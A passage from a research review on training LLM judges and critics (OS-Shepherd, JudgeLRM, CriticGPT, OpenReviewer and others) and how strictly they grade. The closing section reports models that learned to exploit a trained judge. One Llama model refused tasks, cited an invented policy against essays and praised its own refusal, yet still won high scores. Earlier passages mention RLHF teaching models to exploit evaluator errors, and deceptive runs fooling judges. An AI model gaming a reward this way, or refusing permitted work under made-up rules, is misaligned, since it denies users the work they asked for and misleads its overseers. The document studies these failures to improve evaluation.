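The stricter standard carried over to tasks outside the training set. Sun and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of human-written checking programs from three older benchmarks: OSWorld for desktop computers, AndroidWorld for phones, and WebArena for websites. Both OS-Shepherd models agreed with the programs more often than any general open model did, including a Qwen model 44 times the size of the 9B OS-Shepherd model.

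Most of the runs from OSWorld and AndroidWorld were successes, and the general Qwen judges passed nearly everything. OS-Shepherd-9B caught far more of the failures. On WebArena, where most runs had failed, the untrained 9B model did worse than a judge that rejected everything, but the trained one came closer to even-handed than any other judge tested. Sun and colleagues again attribute the change to a shift in the pass mark, with balanced accuracy roughly the same.

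The AndroidWorld result is weaker evidence of transfer than the other two because the phone runs in the training data came from a collection built on AndroidWorld's software. The judge was therefore trained on runs from a similar environment, though with different tasks.

### What labels from biased judges can teach

No person graded the runs that OS-Shepherd learned from, so any mistakes that all the labelling judges shared stayed in its training data.

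Suppose three judges each pass 20% of failed runs, and a developer trains a new judge only on the runs where all three agree. If their mistakes are independent, all three pass a failed run 0.8% of the time and all three reject it 51.2% of the time, so about 1.5% of the failed runs that are kept are mislabeled as passes. Now suppose that half of each judge's mistakes come from deceptive runs that fool all three. Each judge is as accurate as before, but about 14% of the failed runs that are kept are now mislabeled. Almost all of these are deceptive, and the new judge learns to pass them.

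Real judges fall somewhere in between. Sun and colleagues found that the top judges tend to fail on the same hard runs, but that for 99% of the runs in their benchmark, at least one judge in the pool was right. That pool included some severe judges, however, and an ensemble of only strong judges might be unanimously wrong more often.

The filter probably does more harm by discarding hard runs than by mislabelling them. It removed the runs on which the judges disagreed, about 15% of the total, and these likely resemble the hard runs in the benchmark. The trained models therefore got little practice on the cases where they most needed to improve, which may be why their discrimination hardly changed.

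A student can still end up stricter than it began, because the strong judges' labels were much stricter than the untrained model's own verdicts. The trained 9B model's P<sub>+</sub> over all runs, 0.51, is close to those of Claude Opus 4.8 (0.56) and GPT-5.5 (0.60). But a student cannot learn about errors that all its teachers miss. In their trivia experiments, Yue and Vance found no sign that students learn a judge's wrongful fails more readily than its wrongful passes, so leniency towards a recognisable kind of work could spread just as severity did. People could grade a few hundred of the retained runs to measure how much such leniency OS-Shepherd's labels contain.

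### Judges trained mainly on comparisons

Several other trained judges have improved on standard tests, but those tests mostly involve choosing the better of two answers. The "before" figures below are for the same model without the training.

| Judge | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-7B | Agreement with people on PandaLM comparisons | 64.0% | 78.3% |
| FairJudge-8B | Agreement with people on PandaLM comparisons | 69.6% | 76.8% |
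| Think-J-32B | Correct choices on RewardBench | 86.5% | 90.5% |

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives its judge some incentive to score answers at the right level, as well as rank them correctly. The judge scores two answers from 1 to 10. It earns a reward of 2 for ranking them correctly and loses 1.5 for ranking them wrongly. If the ranking is right, it can earn up to 1 more for matching the reference scores and 0.2 for a wide enough gap between them. A judge that gets both scores exactly right earns 3.2. One that adds a point to both scores earns 2.8, and one that adds two or three points to both earns 2.2. The reference scores came from GPT-4, so even a judge that matched them perfectly would only reproduce GPT-4's standard.

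The reward for accurate scores may also have helped with ranking. Without that reward and the smaller one for the gap, agreement with people fell from 78.3% to 75.8%.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on judgments with explicit criteria, then used DPO to teach it to ignore the order, length and formatting of the answers. A final stage rewarded the model for consistency, meaning that its verdicts on single answers fitted its choice between them. Leaving out that stage lowered agreement with people by about two points. However, consistency doesn't make a judge stricter, because a judge that scores two failing answers 9 and 8 and then prefers the first is still consistent.

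In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) began training a judge with only 707 examples, chosen for accuracy, difficulty and variety, with reasoning written by the model DeepSeek-R1. They then rewarded the judge for picking the answer that people had preferred. The best version used fewer than 10,000 examples in all.

Judges probably pass some wrong answers because the writing is polished. To counter this, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built the *OffsetBias* dataset, 8,504 pairs in which the worse answer looked better. For some pairs, they had GPT-4 answer a slightly different question, then paired its fluent but irrelevant reply with a plainer reply to the original question. Adding the pairs to 268,000 ordinary examples improved a Llama 3 judge in every category of three benchmarks. The judge learned to rank the plain correct answer above the polished wrong one, but it might still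 pass both.

### Failure outside the training domain

A judge model can do very well on work like its training examples and badly on other work. The largest JudgeLM model, with 33 billion parameters, agreed with GPT-4's labels 89.0% of the time on JudgeLM's own test set. Huang and colleagues report that it chose correctly only 66.6% of the time on RewardBench, and 39.7% of the time on the reasoning questions, which is worse than chance. A Qwen model of about the same size that had not been trained as a judge scored 86.5% overall.

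Early trained judges also did badly on comparisons designed to mislead them. Park and colleagues tested several on LLMBar, in which many of the wrong answers are attractive but don't follow the instructions. PandaLM chose correctly on 23.4% of these pairs, Auto-J on 27.4%, and two versions of Prometheus 2 on about 40%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. They also scored lower than a Llama 3 8B model that hadn't been trained as a judge (44.8%), although some of that gap is due to the older models they were built on.

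Comparing versions of a single starting model gives clearer evidence that training itself can do harm. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on verdicts from one dataset without reasoning, and its RewardBench score fell from 68.8% to 54.6%. Fine-tuning the original model on the same dataset with reasoning raised the score to 74.8%, and the full Think-J method raised it to 84.1%. The same verdict-only training raised a Qwen model's score from 77.4% to 83.5%, so training without reasoning does not always do harm.

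### Preference training that rewards criticism

OpenAI used preference training to make a model better at finding faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a GPT-4 model on these ratings with ordinary RLHF and called it CriticGPT.

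CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same saved model. For a closer comparison, the researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT on less data, with settings similar to CriticGPT's. On code whose bugs people had already identified, CriticGPT caught more of the bugs, and a larger share of its complaints were justified. The researchers estimate that a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT on planted bugs.

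This is strong evidence against the idea that preference training must make a model reluctant to criticise. The effect of preference training depends on what raters reward, and these raters rewarded critiques that found real bugs, which they could recognise because they had planted the bugs themselves. When the team left out the altered code, the critics became much worse, possibly because raters disagreed more about which critique was better when they didn't know where the bug was. The experiment with planted bugs is the reverse of the one by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF taught a model to exploit errors that hurried evaluators couldn't see.

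CriticGPT also raised trivial issues and reported nonexistent bugs far more often than people did. Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance with a search procedure that favoured longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which setting would be best for training other models. Most of the code in CriticGPT's training contained a bug, which may have biased the model toward reporting bugs.

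The critic could also find problems outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who could read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without critiques rated supposedly flawless answers similarly poorly 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the critic chose the answers in the first group and its critiques may have swayed the reviewers.

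A critic can be rewarded for the results of its feedback instead of people's opinions of it. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic according to how well another model's code performed after being revised with the critic's feedback. The critics raised the share of programs that passed their tests, and also worked as accurate reward models. This training doesn't reward flattery, and it rewards an invented bug only if that somehow leads to better code.

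### Learning from human reviewers

Training a model to imitate human reviewers can also remove its leniency. In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 79,000 reviews from two machine-learning conferences. They then compared several models' recommendations for 400 new papers, on a scale from 1 to 10, with those of human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Average recommendation | Average distance from the human average |
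|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.4 | – |
| OpenReviewer | 5.4 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before this training | 8.1 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 2.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 | 2.77 |

The inflation disappeared, but these figures don't show that the model can tell a good paper from a bad one. The human scores had a standard deviation of 1.2. If they roughly followed a bell curve, a reviewer that gave every paper a 5.4 would be off by about 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 points on average, the same as OpenReviewer's error. As with OS-Shepherd, training clearly corrected how strictly the model grades, but it is much less certain that it improved the model's ability to tell good work from bad.

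Idahl and Ahmadi also had GPT-4o decide which of two machine-written reviews was closer to the human ones. It chose OpenReviewer's review in 60% to 76% of comparisons, depending on the other model. This is some evidence that the content of OpenReviewer's reviews improved, although the judge was also an LLM. The training papers came mainly from machine learning, and reviewers in other fields may apply different standards.

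### Separate evaluators in practice

AI companies also make evaluators stricter without retraining them. Anthropic describes a system in which one agent designs web pages and a separate agent evaluates them. The separate evaluator was still inclined to be generous towards model-written work, but Anthropic found it "far more tractable" to make that evaluator sceptical than to make the first agent critical of its own work.

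According to InfoQ (2026), the team calibrated the evaluator with worked examples and four criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The evaluator opens the pages and tries them out before writing its critique, so it doesn't have to rely on the designer's account. Neither source reports TPR or TNR, so this is a practitioner's judgment and not a measurement, but it fits the results from CriticGPT. Because the evaluator only evaluates, a developer can make it more critical without making the model that does the work worse at it.

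### Models that learn to deceive a trained judge

A judge that is accurate on ordinary work can still fail when another model trains against it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge, the large open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen judges to give the same scores, some immediately and others after reasoning. Because the smaller judges learned from scores for individual answers, the training penalised them for being more generous than the reference judge.

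The researchers then used each judge's scores as the reward for other models. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | How the trained models scored with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Poorly in the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking criteria | 0.90 | Poorly in the end |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 0.86 | Poorly in the end |
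| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 0.89 | Very well |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 0.86 | Very well |

Agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers did not predict which judges would resist exploitation. The 14B judge with marking criteria agreed most closely, but models trained on its scores still learned to exploit it. It gave them nearly the maximum score, while the reference judge rated them lower and lower. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the exploitation.

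The high scores in the last two rows were misleading as well. The researchers read answers from a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, it refused, cited an invented policy against writing essays, marked the end of its response, then added a note praising the refusal as correct. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected did much the same. The reference judge kept giving these answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

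The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the Llama model beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Models trained from Qwen did less well there, so the result depends partly on which model is trained. The Llama model's scores rose sharply only after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, so a shorter run might not have revealed the problem.

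A post-trained evaluator can be even-handed on a fixed test set and still give top marks to worthless work of a kind the set doesn't include. Its true positive and true negative rates on that set won't reveal this. To find out, a developer who plans to use the evaluator as a reward would need to train a model against it for as long as the real training will last, and have people read what that model writes.
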